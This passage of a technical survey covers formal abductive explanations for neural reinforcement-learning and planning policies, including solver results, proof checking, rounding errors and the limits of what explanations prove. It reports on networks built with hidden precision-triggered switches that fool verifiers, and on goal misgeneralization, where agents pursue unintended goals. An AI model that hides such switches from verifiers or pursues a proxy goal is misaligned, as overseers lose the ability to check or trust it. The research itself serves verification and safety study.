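| Smallest | Unrolling | 405 s | 14 (32) | 29.8% | 2,228 s | 6 (10) | 27.1% |
| Smallest | Each step alone | 4 s | 35 (98) | 98.3% | 77 s | 17 (37) | 100% |
| Smallest | Recursive forward search | 1,396 s | 7 (9) | 17.9% | 637 s | 6 (11) | 28.8% |
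| Smallest | Reverse enumeration | 39 s | 7 (16) | 99.7% | 267 s | 5 (10) | 96.8% |

Forward deletion cut the average time from 304 seconds to 1 on GridWorld, but only from 1,084 seconds to 764 on TurtleBot. Explaining each TurtleBot step alone takes about a second with the same number of queries, also with one copy of the network in each, so the number of copies can't be why forward deletion is still slow there. Unlike those queries, the forward queries contain the earlier states and the transitions between them. They also leave far more features free, since forward deletion keeps 6 features on average instead of 24. Either difference could account for the extra time.

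The TurtleBot explanations are short largely because the sliding window repeats most laser readings from one step to the next. An eight-step run has 72 features, but these contain at most 14 different laser readings, one distance, and one angle that determines all the other angles. An explanation of the whole run therefore never needs more than 16 features. An explanation made by joining separate ones can list the same reading several times.

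### Averages that leave out the failures

Each method's average time covers only the runs it solved, so a method that fails on hard runs can look faster than one that solves them. On TurtleBot, forward deletion solved about 38 more runs than unrolling, and these were probably hard.

A rough correction is to count every timeout as three hours, the shortest limit of any run. The average for unrolling on TurtleBot then rises from 1,084 seconds to about 1,940, and the average for forward deletion rises from 764 to about 1,060. The correction matters much more for smallest explanations. On GridWorld, it raises unrolling from 405 seconds to about 7,700 and reverse enumeration from 39 to about 74, so the gap grows from a factor of ten to about a hundred. The true averages would be even higher, because longer runs had longer limits.

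The share of runs each method solved also depends on run length, and many of the runs are short. Each task has 100 runs of each length from one to six steps, and only 47 TurtleBot runs are longer than that. In the search for smallest explanations, unrolling solved about 277 GridWorld runs and 175 TurtleBot runs, slightly fewer than the 300 GridWorld runs with at most three steps and the 200 TurtleBot runs with at most two. Bassan and colleagues report that unrolling fails as runs get longer, so it probably solved few runs beyond three steps in GridWorld or two in TurtleBot. Reverse enumeration solved about 928 GridWorld runs and 626 TurtleBot runs, which must include many of the longest.

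On GridWorld, the recursive forward search did even worse than unrolling. Its queries are small, each containing only one copy of the network, but there can be too many of them because the search may have to try all 256 subsets of the eight features at every step.

### Sizes that do not fit together

Two of the methods that should return smallest explanations give different sizes for GridWorld. The largest explanation has 32 features with unrolling and 16 with reverse enumeration, and the averages are 14 and 7, respectively. The two methods solved different sets of runs, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because all smallest explanations of a run have the same size and reverse enumeration solved all but about three runs.

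The slight difference between the two methods' definitions should have the opposite effect. Unrolling tests equation 4, which lets later features account for earlier actions, so its smallest sets should be no larger than the smallest prefix-sufficient ones. The discrepancy may come from the flaw in the printed version of reverse enumeration, which can miss contrastive sets and then return a set too small to be sufficient. Unrolling may also have returned sets that were not the smallest. Bassan and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

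The results for abductive explanations on GridWorld are also puzzling. Unrolling returned a set of all 112 features of a 14-step run. But the target never moves, so fixing its two coordinates at one step fixes them at the other 13, and at least 26 of the 112 features are unnecessary. Forward deletion's largest set has 78 features, but under the printed transition rules it should keep each of the four coordinates at most once and each of the four obstacle readings at most once per step, for a total of at most 60 features over 14 steps.

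Sets like these would result if the code kept a feature whenever a single query timed out, or if it used a looser relation than the one in the paper. The sets could still be sufficient in either case. It would be unwise to rely on the exact GridWorld sizes until someone reruns the code. The TurtleBot results from unrolling and forward deletion stay within the limit of 16 features.

### Results for planning problems

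Selvey and colleagues tested longer runs, but with a special kind of policy called an Action Schema Network (ASNet). An ASNet has a small module for every action and every proposition, which is a yes/no fact such as "ball 3 is in room A". Modules of the same type share weights, so one trained policy can handle problems of different sizes, and the network grows with the problem. Selvey and colleagues wrote these networks as mixed-integer programs, which are sets of linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers, and tested them with the commercial solver Gurobi.

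They used four standard planning domains, with a limit of three hours per explanation, or four hours for Gripper:

| Domain | Problems | Solved by the policy | Explained, of those solved | Steps | Solver calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 90, with 2 to 10 blocks | 71% | all | 2 to 26 | 17 to 2,176 |
| Gripper (carrying balls between two rooms) | 15, with 1 to 15 balls | all | 93% | 3 to 41 | 16 to 1,442 |
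| n-Puzzle (sliding tiles) | 11, on a 2 × 2 grid | all | all | 1 to 6 | not reported |
| Parking (rearranging cars) | 22, with 2 cars and 2 to 4 curbs | 55% | all | 1 to 6 | not reported |

The published results leave out ten of these problems because of numerical errors in the solver.

The naive algorithm, which unrolls the policy, was 5 to 10 times slower on the problems it could solve. It handled the short plans for n-Puzzle and Parking, but failed on the largest Blocksworld problems and on Gripper problems with more than four balls. With four balls, a robot that carries two at a time needs about 11 steps. The faster algorithm handled Gripper problems with up to 14 balls and 41 steps.

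The number of solver calls alone doesn't determine the running time. Blocksworld needed more calls than Gripper, because the algorithm could often test a proposition over many steps before deciding whether to keep it. But Blocksworld still scaled best, because each call was easy. Gripper scaled worst, partly because tied scores forced the solver to run again with tie-breaking constraints, which made the call much slower. With one to nine balls, only the problems with an odd number of balls needed these constraints, and their running times were longer.

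Selvey and colleagues also found that solver calls generally became harder as the algorithm removed propositions. Proving that no counterexample exists takes longer when more of the state is free. Counterexamples become easier to find, but the algorithm restores the proposition each time the solver finds one, so later calls remain hard. The same effect may explain part of forward deletion's running time on TurtleBot, where its sets were much shorter than the joined ones.

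In Gripper, most explanations contained only the actual locations of the robot and the balls, which make up a quarter of the input propositions. The remaining location propositions follow from these, since a ball in one room can't also be in the other. The n-Puzzle explanations were small because many of the input propositions describe which squares are neighbours, and those never change.

The size of the policy was as much an obstacle as the length of the plan. For these experiments, Selvey and colleagues trained sparse ASNets, in which most modules matter so little that they can be deleted. They could not train sparse policies that solved larger n-Puzzle or Parking problems, and the ordinary ASNets were too large for the solver, so faster handling of steps would not have helped on those problems.

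### Runs that never end

When the question is why an agent never reaches its goal, there is no obvious number of steps at which to stop. If the policy and the model are deterministic and there are finitely many states, such an agent must eventually revisit a state and then repeat the same loop forever.

Selvey and colleagues point out that a long enough finite explanation then also covers the infinite sequence. Their bound on the number of steps needed depends on the length of the loop and the total number of states, which can exceed a million with only 20 yes/no features. They add that better bounds may exist.

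If effects are unconditional, as their algorithm assumes, their theorem implies a better bound, because it is enough to explain every action up to the first repeated state. The partial state at each step contains the features fixed at the start and all the features that earlier actions have set. When the agent repeats the loop, it visits the same states, and each partial state contains at least the features it contained on the first pass. The features that forced each action on the first pass therefore force it again on every later pass.

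The robot's run is an example if going sets x2 to 0 and changes nothing else. The robot moves from (1,1,1) to (1,0,1) and stays in that state while it keeps going. The set {x3} explains the first two actions, so it also explains why the robot goes at every step.

This argument fails when actions have conditional effects. Suppose the robot also has a timer that counts down whenever it is on and stops the robot at zero, and that the timer is off in the recorded run. The set {x3} still explains the first two actions. But if the timer starts at 100, the robot will stop later, so an explanation of the infinite run must include that the timer is off. Selvey and colleagues did not test any infinite runs, because they explained only plans that reached the goal within 150 steps.

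Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, define explanations for infinite runs directly. Their systems have finitely many states, and at each step the system reads an input, produces an output and moves to its next state. An explanation accounts for a property of the whole run, written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A sufficient reason is a set of inputs at particular times such that every run with those inputs at those times has the property.

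One example is an arbiter that decides which of two users may access a resource. It grants every request from user 1, but it grants requests from user 2 only until user 1 makes a first request, and never again after that. If both users make a request at every step, user 2 never gets access. The single event "user 1 makes a request at time 0" is a minimal sufficient reason for this over the whole infinite run.

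Some properties have no minimal reason of this kind. In the same run, user 1 gets access infinitely often. Any infinite set of user 1's requests guarantees this, but removing one request always leaves another infinite set, so deletion would never finish. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe solve this by also allowing reasons that are temporal properties, such as "user 1 makes infinitely many requests". They prove that every result has exactly one weakest input property that guarantees it. This property is the same for every run with that result, so it describes the system more than any particular run.

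Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that checking whether a set of events is sufficient is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains both NP and Σ₂ᴾ. They also prove that checking minimality is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and they give a doubly exponential upper bound. Part of the difficulty comes from translating the logical formula into an automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. In small tests, their prototype checked temporal reasons in about 0.4 seconds. They wrote the systems and runs for these tests into the code by hand, and none involved a neural network.

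### Why finite-state systems are easier

Long runs become much less of a problem once someone has listed a system's states. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) study deterministic automata, which read a word one character at a time and then accept or reject it. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of positions whose characters guarantee the result. In one example, an automaton accepts the word bbbbb. The third b is enough to explain this by itself, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a b in that position. One might instead name the first two letters as the reason, since the automaton reaches an accepting state after reading them, but they are not needed.

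Deletion finds one such explanation in time proportional to |Σ|·m·n², where |Σ| is the number of different characters, m the number of states and n the length of the word. The time grows only with the square of the length because the current state contains everything about the past that can affect the result. The algorithm can therefore test a candidate by tracking which of the m states are possible after each character.

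Their definition also allows a free position to stand for a string of any length, so an explanation can cover words longer or shorter than the original. This can require more fixed characters. In one example, fixing the e in the second position is enough to guarantee that an automaton rejects ceccd, as long as every free position holds exactly one character. If free positions may hold longer strings, the explanation must also fix the third character.

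Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested the harder task of listing all the explanations, of which there can be exponentially many. They used automata with 10 to 2,500 states, plus one with 30,590, and words of up to 2,557 characters. Completed searches took about 20 seconds on average, but around 1,000 of the maze problems reached the ten-minute limit. In the maze problems, the word is a path, and the automaton rejects paths that hit a wall or miss the exit. The researchers mention reinforcement-learning policies as a motivation but did not test any.

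The same idea would work for GridWorld, whose four coordinates and four obstacle readings allow only 10⁴ × 3⁴ = 810,000 states. A computer can calculate and store the policy's action in each. To test a candidate explanation, it would start with all states that agree with the first recorded state on the fixed features, and check that the policy takes the recorded action in each. It would then follow the transition relation to every possible next state, discard those that disagree with the features fixed at the second step, and repeat the check. This test, which neither of the 2023 papers uses, is exact for prefix-sufficiency, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

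TurtleBot's readings are continuous, so its states would first have to be divided into a finite number of regions. This abstraction must include every possible transition, and it will usually include some impossible ones. Like a transition relation that is too loose, it keeps proofs of sufficiency valid but can lengthen the explanations. The survey by Marzari and colleagues describes verifiers that use finite abstractions of neural policies and others that carry a region of possible states forward through time. The number of abstract states can grow exponentially in the first kind, while the regions in the second become less precise as the horizon gets longer. Both kinds check safety and similar properties, and using them to compute abductive explanations would take further work.

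### How large the policies can be

Most verifiers still analyse one decision at a time. Only three of the approaches that Marzari and colleagues compare cover several steps, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees, which are too weak to prove sufficiency. There is also no standard set of multi-step problems for comparing tools. For single decisions, the comparison uses small tasks such as CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and ACAS Xu (a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions). The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each. TurtleBot's policy is much smaller, but unrolling it over five steps produces a network with more than 300 ReLUs.

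On the reinforcement-learning tasks, tools based on bound propagation were consistently faster than exact solvers as the number of queries grew. Both 2023 studies used exact solvers, so a current tool might well shorten their running times, especially for forward deletion.

Policies with memory are harder still. A recurrent policy carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next, so its action depends on earlier observations as well as the current one. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) measured how often such policies choose an undesirable action across the hidden states that can occur. On navigation tasks, an exact method took 223 seconds for a policy with 4 hidden units and 1,051 seconds for one with 8. With 12 units, it did not finish within 45 minutes.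 The grid also grew from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16, so the number of units was not the only cause. Measuring how often something happens is also harder than finding out whether it can happen at all.

Their own method samples hidden states and uses a trained classifier to discard those that the agent's history could not have produced. It handled policies with up to 32 units in less than a tenth of a second. On the smallest grid, sampling without the classifier gave an estimate of about 24% for the rate of undesirable actions, while the exact rate was 1.4%. Even with the classifier, the method returns only an estimate, for example one within 1 percentage point of the true rate with 99% confidence. So, like random testing, it could reject a candidate set of features but could not prove that the set is sufficient.

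## Checking that a returned explanation is correct

Anyone who presents an abductive explanation claims that the fixed features force the recorded action and that they would no longer do so if any one of them were removed from the set. A reviewer can check the second claim by running the policy on the counterexamples the solver found, one for each feature it kept. The only evidence for the first claim, sufficiency, is the solver's UNSAT answer, which doesn't include an input the reviewer could run the policy on.

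### Replaying the counterexamples

For the robot at (1,1,1), deletion may return {x1, x2}, keeping x1 because of the state (0,1,0) and x2 because of (1,0,0). To check x1, a reviewer confirms that x2 still has its observed value in (0,1,0) and that the other two readings are within their domains, then runs the policy on that state and sees the robot stop. This shows that x1 can't be dropped from the explanation, even if the solver has bugs.

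Over several steps, a counterexample is a short run of states. For example, the explanation ({x1, x2}, {x3}) needs x3 at the second step because of the run (1,1,0), (1,0,0). The reviewer must also check that the transition relation permits the move from the first state to the second, given the action the policy takes. The run can end where the action changes under prefix-sufficiency, but under equation 4 it must last for all k steps and match the features fixed later.

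Counterexamples also give a lower bound on the size of any explanation, through the contrastive sets they reveal. For a single action with nine features, a short program can compute this bound without a verifier by trying all 512 subsets of the features.

A counterexample that fails on replay is fairly harmless, since it may only make the explanation longer than necessary. If the final UNSAT answer is wrong, there is no guarantee that the explanation is sufficient for the policy's actions.

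### What a proof of UNSAT contains

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended the Marabou verifier to record a proof when it returns UNSAT. The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits, with one branch for each mode of the ReLU being split. Each leaf holds a short calculation showing that the constraints collected along its path contradict each other.

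Checking the robot's explanation {x3} takes only two leaves. Let z = x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − 1 be the input of the robot's ReLU and g the output. The query is to find a state where the robot stops (g ≤ 0.5), with x3 fixed at 1 and x1 and x2 each ranging from 0 to 1.

- In the zero mode, z ≤ 0. Rearranging the equation gives z − x1 − x2 − 2·x3 + 1 = 0, but the left side is at most 0 − 0 − 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, so it can't equal 0.
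- In the positive mode, g − z = 0. Adding this to the same equation gives g − x1 − x2 − 2·x3 + 1 = 0, and now the left side is at most 0.5 − 0 − 0 − 2 + 1 = −0.5.

A leaf stores only the multipliers for combining the equations. Here, the multipliers are all 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. The tree can also contain lemmas, which are bounds that the verifier derived from a ReLU. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5.

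A separate proof checker confirms that the root matches the query, that every split covers both modes, that each lemma follows a permitted rule and that each leaf gives a contradiction. It doesn't search for anything, so it can be much simpler than a verifier.

To check an explanation of a single action, a reviewer needs only one proof, for the final set, rather than a proof of every UNSAT answer obtained during deletion. Over several steps, an explanation from forward deletion needs at most one proof per step, each about one copy of the network, while unrolling needs a single proof about k copies.

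### How large the proofs are, and who checks the checker

The number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, because the tree may need a leaf for every combination of modes. No proof format is likely to prevent this in general, because if every UNSAT answer had a proof of polynomial size, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most theorists doubt.

Isac and colleagues tested their method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where 113 queries returned UNSAT. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected 77 leaves in 16 queries. cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, then proved each of those 77 cases in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right even where its proofs were faulty. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. However, the researchers had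 to switch off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds. The proofs also don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, so a bug there could go unnoticed.

Many of the recorded lemmas are unnecessary. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, work backwards from each leaf to find the lemmas it depends on and delete the rest. Their best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

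Another way to shrink a proof is to make it about a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts, one for a reduced network and one showing that the reduced network's output range always contains the original output. In the paper's example, three hidden neurons with outputs in [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. Their total contribution lies in [−0.55, −0.45], so the reduced network can replace them by adding that interval to the output. The checker only has to repeat this arithmetic. Elboher and colleagues expect considerably smaller proofs, but had not yet implemented the method and give no measurements. Explanation methods that merge neurons to save time would need a two-part proof like this one.

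The checker may also contain mistakes. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors like the verifier it checks. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents an alternative checker written in Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove their programs correct. The paper includes a machine-checked proof of the version of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the Imandra checker as the first certified checker for neural-network verification.

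Bassan and colleagues used Marabou but report no such proofs for their explanations. For GridWorld, they ran Marabou with Gurobi's linear-programming solver. The proofs come from Marabou's own solver, so certifying the GridWorld results would probably mean rerunning the final queries with it.

### Timeouts and tied scores

If deletion keeps a feature because its query timed out, a reviewer can tell that the feature is doubtful because it has no counterexample. Software that counts a timeout as UNSAT is unsound. If the robot's query for {x1} timed out, such software could return {x1} as an explanation, even though the robot stops in (1,0,0). A reviewer would notice that the returned set has no proof.

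For methods that collect contrastive sets, keeping only the sets the verifier has confirmed can produce an insufficient explanation. Reverse enumeration adds a set only after a SAT answer, so a timeout may leave out a real contrastive set and make the explanation too small. If any query timed out, the explanation therefore needs a separate sufficiency test.

A query that mishandles ties can keep unnecessary features or drop necessary ones. Suppose stopping scored 1 instead of 0.5, so that (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) were ties. If the policy goes when the scores are equal, the explanations at (1,1,1) are still {x3} and {x1, x2}. If it stops, they are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. A query that treats every tie as a change of action is safe but may keep unnecessary features. Replaying the supposed counterexample exposes this error, because the policy still takes the recorded action. A query that checks only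 whether another action scores strictly higher can miss ties that the policy breaks in that action's favour. Its UNSAT answer may then be wrong about the policy even if the proof is valid, because the mistake is in the query.

### Rounding errors and deployed software

The planning study shows how numerical error can enter a result. Its networks use the ELU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative z into e^z − 1. Gurobi approximates this curve with straight line segments. Selvey and colleagues set the permitted error to 10⁻⁶ and let integer variables differ from whole numbers by up to 10⁻⁹. Even so, they had to exclude eight Blocksworld problems and two Parking problems because a solver call had violated a constraint by more than 0.5.

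That limit is generous. In (1,1,0), the robot's score for going is only 0.5 above its score for stopping, so an error of 0.5 could cancel the difference. The filter catches bad counterexamples, which replay would catch too. It can't catch a real counterexample that the solver overlooks because of rounding, since the solver can measure violations only in solutions it has found.

A safety margin helps with both rounding and ties. The query can cover states where a rival action comes within some distance δ of winning, not just states where it wins. An UNSAT answer then holds as long as the total error in the difference between the scores stays below δ. With x3 fixed, the robot's score for going is at least 1, so any δ below 0.5 works.

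A deployed network may also behave differently from the one that was verified. Verifiers analyse the network as if its arithmetic were exact, but computers round after every operation, so the result depends on the precision and the order of the operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like this in a handwritten-digit classifier and used them to switch its behaviour. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

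The eight verifiers tested, which did not include Marabou, all missed a switch triggered by precision and the hardest of three switches triggered by the order of addition. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem, because the deployed network doesn't use it.

Szász and colleagues built these networks to deceive verifiers, so their experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary policy goes wrong. In a small, untampered policy, rounding probably matters only where two scores are almost equal, and a margin would cover those cases. The same can't be assumed of a policy from an untrusted source. Szász and colleagues suggest that verification could be sound for a deployment that always adds in the same order, if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. For GridWorld, it is simpler to run the deployed program on all 810,000 states and use its actual outputs.

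### Testing explanations from other methods

A sufficient set of features must share a feature with every contrastive set, so a reviewer can reject any proposed set by finding one contrastive set that it misses. For the robot at (1,1,1), {x2} is not sufficient because it shares no feature with the contrastive set {x1, x3}, and the state (0,1,0) is a counterexample. Confirming that a proposed set is sufficient requires either checking it against a complete collection of minimal contrastive sets or getting an UNSAT answer.

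Bassan and colleagues used this test on the feature-scoring methods LIME and SHAP. For each run they computed an explanation by reverse enumeration, let LIME and SHAP choose the same number of features, and checked whether the choice hit every contrastive set they had found. The table gives the share of choices that passed:

| Steps | GridWorld, LIME | GridWorld, SHAP | TurtleBot, LIME | TurtleBot, SHAP |
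|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 2% | 20% | 23% |
| 2 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 6 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are good evidence that a list of high-scoring features isn't guaranteed to be sufficient. They are weaker evidence that the scores are useless, because neither LIME nor SHAP is designed to return sufficient sets. The required size also makes the test as hard as possible. If the reference explanation is a smallest one, LIME or SHAP passes only if the features it selects are exactly a smallest explanation, even though a set with one more feature might have been sufficient.

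Randomly chosen features also become much less likely to form a correct explanation as the number of steps grows. No GridWorld explanation in the study had fewer than five features, and there are 56 ways to choose five of the eight features in a single state. A random choice would therefore pass at least 1.8% of the time, so SHAP's 2% is no better than guessing. An eight-step run has 64 features and about 7.6 million sets of five, so the success rate of any method that ignores the transition relation was likely to fall steeply.

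For longer runs, the test also has the weaknesses of reverse enumeration, so it may reject a set that satisfies equation 4 or pass one that is insufficient. The single-step figures avoid both problems, but they all come from small policies with eight or nine inputs, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

A fairer comparison would add features in the order of their LIME or SHAP scores until the verifier returned UNSAT, then compare the sizes of the resulting sets. The scores would also become useful for finding explanations, since deletion could start from one of these sets and produce a proved explanation.

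### A reviewer's checklist

- Obtain the policy, the recorded run, the allowed feature values, the transition relation, the tie-breaking rule and the definition of sufficiency. Check that the queries match them.
- Replay one counterexample for each feature in the explanation, using the deployed program. Treat a feature without a counterexample as possibly unnecessary.
- Ask for a proof of each final UNSAT answer and run it through an independent checker. If there is no proof, repeat the final queries with a different solver.
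- Find out how the software handled timeouts. Reject a set whose sufficiency depends on one.
- Compare the proved margin between the scores with the solver's tolerances and the rounding error of the deployed program.
- Run the deployed policy from many random states that match the fixed features. A single different action in a permitted run disproves sufficiency.

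## What an explanation establishes about the agent, and what it leaves open

A correct multi-step explanation, in the prefix-sufficient sense, proves one statement:

> For every step i from 1 to k, the network N with its tie-breaking rule takes the recorded action a(i) at step i in any sequence of i states that meets three conditions. The states use only the allowed feature values, they follow the transition relation T under the actions N takes, and they match the recorded run on every feature fixed up to step i.

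If the set is an abductive explanation, the statement also becomes false as soon as we free any one of the fixed features.

For the robot's run through (1,1,1) and (1,0,1), the explanation ({x3}, ∅) means that this network makes the robot go at both steps whenever x3 starts at 1, provided that all readings are 0 or 1 and x3 never changes during a run. If x1 and x2 could also be −1, the robot would stop in (−1,−1,1). If x3 could change, the robot might stop at the second step. Training the network further or adding a third step would require a new proof.

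People are often tempted to conclude more than this from an explanation.

### "An omitted feature does not matter"

A feature omitted from one explanation can still appear in another. At (1,1,1), the explanation {x1, x2} omits x3, which proves that x3 can't change the action while x1 and x2 keep their values. But x3 is also sufficient by itself, so {x3} is another explanation. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a feature *relevant* if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation of the output, *necessary* if it occurs in all of them, and *irrelevant* if it occurs in none. At (1,1,1), all three features are relevant and none is necessary. At (1,0,1), the only explanation is {x3}, so x3 is necessary and the other two are irrelevant.

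One query decides whether a feature is necessary, but deciding whether it is relevant is harder because a solver may have to search through many sets. For neural networks, Huang and colleagues place the relevance problem in Σ₂ᴾ, which also contains the search for a smallest explanation. Confirming that a feature t is relevant is easier, because if a set is sufficient with t and insufficient without it, every explanation inside that set contains t. At (1,1,1), {x1, x2} is sufficient and {x2} is not, so two queries confirm that x1 is relevant.

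Even an irrelevant feature can affect what the policy does elsewhere. At (1,1,0) the only explanation is {x1, x2}, so x3 is irrelevant there. But if x1 changed to 0, x3 would decide whether the robot goes. Someone who suspects a feature therefore has to choose between three claims:

| Claim about x3 | Test | At (1,1,1) | At (1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing it alone can change this action (necessary) | One query with only x3 free | false | false |
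| It occurs in some explanation of this action (relevant) | A search over sets of features | true | false |
| It can change the action in some state | One query about two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in x3 | true | true |

Over several steps, a feature may also be missing because its value carries over from an earlier step, as x3 does in ({x3}, ∅).

Links between features can also produce redundant explanations. If x1 = 1 always comes with x3 = 1, both {x1} and {x3} explain the action at (1,1,1). *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring such links can increase the number of redundant explanations, and it filters them by coverage, the set of inputs to which an explanation applies. Here {x1} covers two permitted states and {x3} covers those two and two more, so {x1} is redundant.

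A single explanation doesn't rank features either. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) gives the example of a decision with three explanations: age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank alone. A person who sees only the first can't tell whether age matters more than credit score. The paper therefore combines all the explanations into a score for each feature.

The ranking then depends on the scoring rule. Cuartas Granada and colleagues describe formal feature attribution, which scores a feature by the share of explanations that contain it. At (1,1,1) each of the robot's features scores 1/2, although only x3 is sufficient alone. Marques-Silva describes another approach, which borrows from measures of voting power and treats sufficient sets as winning coalitions. If we add the robot's features one at a time, x3 makes the set sufficient in four of the six possible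 orders, and x1 and x2 each do so in one. x3 therefore scores 2/3 and the other two score 1/6 each, which seems closer to what most people would mean by importance.

### "The action is safe"

Every action the policy takes has an explanation, including its mistakes. If x3 = 1 means that an obstacle is directly ahead, the explanation {x3} proves that the robot drives at it whatever its other sensors read. Selvey and colleagues make a similar point about Yvette's wasted trip to the cash machine in the rain, which their method can explain as readily as a good plan.

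An explanation can be useful after a mistake because it proves something about many states, not only the one where the error was observed. Proving that the policy *never* makes the mistake requires a separate query, whose input condition describes the dangerous states rather than the recorded one. Marzari and colleagues distinguish safety guarantees, such as collision avoidance, from robustness to noise and from reachability, which includes completing the task. A planning explanation can guarantee that the agent reaches the goal without proving that the route is short or harmless.

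### "The agent will act the same way again"

The certificate fixes each feature in the set at one exact value. If a TurtleBot explanation includes a laser reading of 0.4137, the proof does not cover a reading of 0.4138. Continuous readings hardly ever repeat exactly, so the real robot may never again be in a state that the explanation covers. GridWorld does not have this problem because its coordinates change in steps of 0.1.

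A simple remedy is to let the fixed features vary by up to ε while the free ones keep their full range. If the robot's sensors can read any number from 0 to 1, it goes when x1 + x2 + 2·x3 exceeds 1.5. At (1,1,1), the result depends on how much noise the explanation has to tolerate:

| Noise ε in the fixed features | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|
| less than 0.25 | {x3} and {x1, x2} |
| at least 0.25, less than 0.5 | {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} |
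| at least 0.5, less than 0.625 | {x1, x2, x3} |
| 0.625 or more | none |

An explanation can also state an inequality instead of a value. "x3 is above 0.75" guarantees that the robot goes and covers far more states than "x3 is 1". Marques-Silva notes that efficient algorithms exist for some explanations of this kind. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) develops the related idea of general sufficient reasons, weaker conditions that can convey more about a decision than exact values do.

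Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust to noise at every step and still violate a safety requirement over a long run, because small errors accumulate.

A single-step explanation guarantees the same action at any later step where the fixed features have the same values, provided that the network stays the same and has no memory. If x3 is 1 at step 1,000, the robot goes. But the proof does not show that x3 will be 1 at that step. Likewise, an explanation of eight GridWorld steps guarantees nothing about the ninth step, or about a run in which a fixed feature differs from its recorded value.

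### "This shows what the agent is after"

A second robot, whose score for going is ReLU(2·x3 − 1), goes only if x3 is 1. If x3 signals that a target is in view, we would naturally describe this robot as seeking the target. The first robot also goes when x1 and x2 are both 1, whether or not there is a target. At (1,0,1) both robots go, and both have the single explanation {x3}, so someone who saw only that explanation could not tell which robot it came from. The robots differ in only one of the eight states, (1,1,0), where the first goes and the second stops.

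Trained agents show the same ambiguity. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. introduced the term in 2022 with a series of demonstrations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts one early experiment, in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin. It learned to go to the end of the level instead, because doing so nearly always led it to the coin during training.

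In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse when this can happen. In their main example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Going to the corner is then a proxy for going to the cheese, and only mazes with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two. They prove that if such mazes are rare enough in training, a policy that always heads for the corner can count as almost optimal. They propose training on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In theory this prevents the problem, but in their experiments it reduced the problem without always removing it.

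Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some of them in two stages with different objects. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first. One score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage often remained after the second.

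An abductive explanation of a training maze could hardly have revealed these preferences. If it fixes the pixels that show a red cross, it fixes the colour and the shape together, so an agent that seeks crosses and an agent that seeks red things could have the same explanation. (The images are also far larger than the inputs of the policies that formal methods have explained so far.)

Sufficient sets are better at ruling a goal *out*. Suppose we fix the mouse's position and the walls, leave the cheese free, and get UNSAT. The mouse then takes the same first step wherever the cheese is. If the way to the cheese sometimes starts in another direction, the mouse is not following the cheese in that maze. The allowed values must include cheese positions that were rare in training, though. A constraint learned from the training data could exclude them, and the proof would then miss the states that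 matter most. This test seems promising, but none of these studies tried it.

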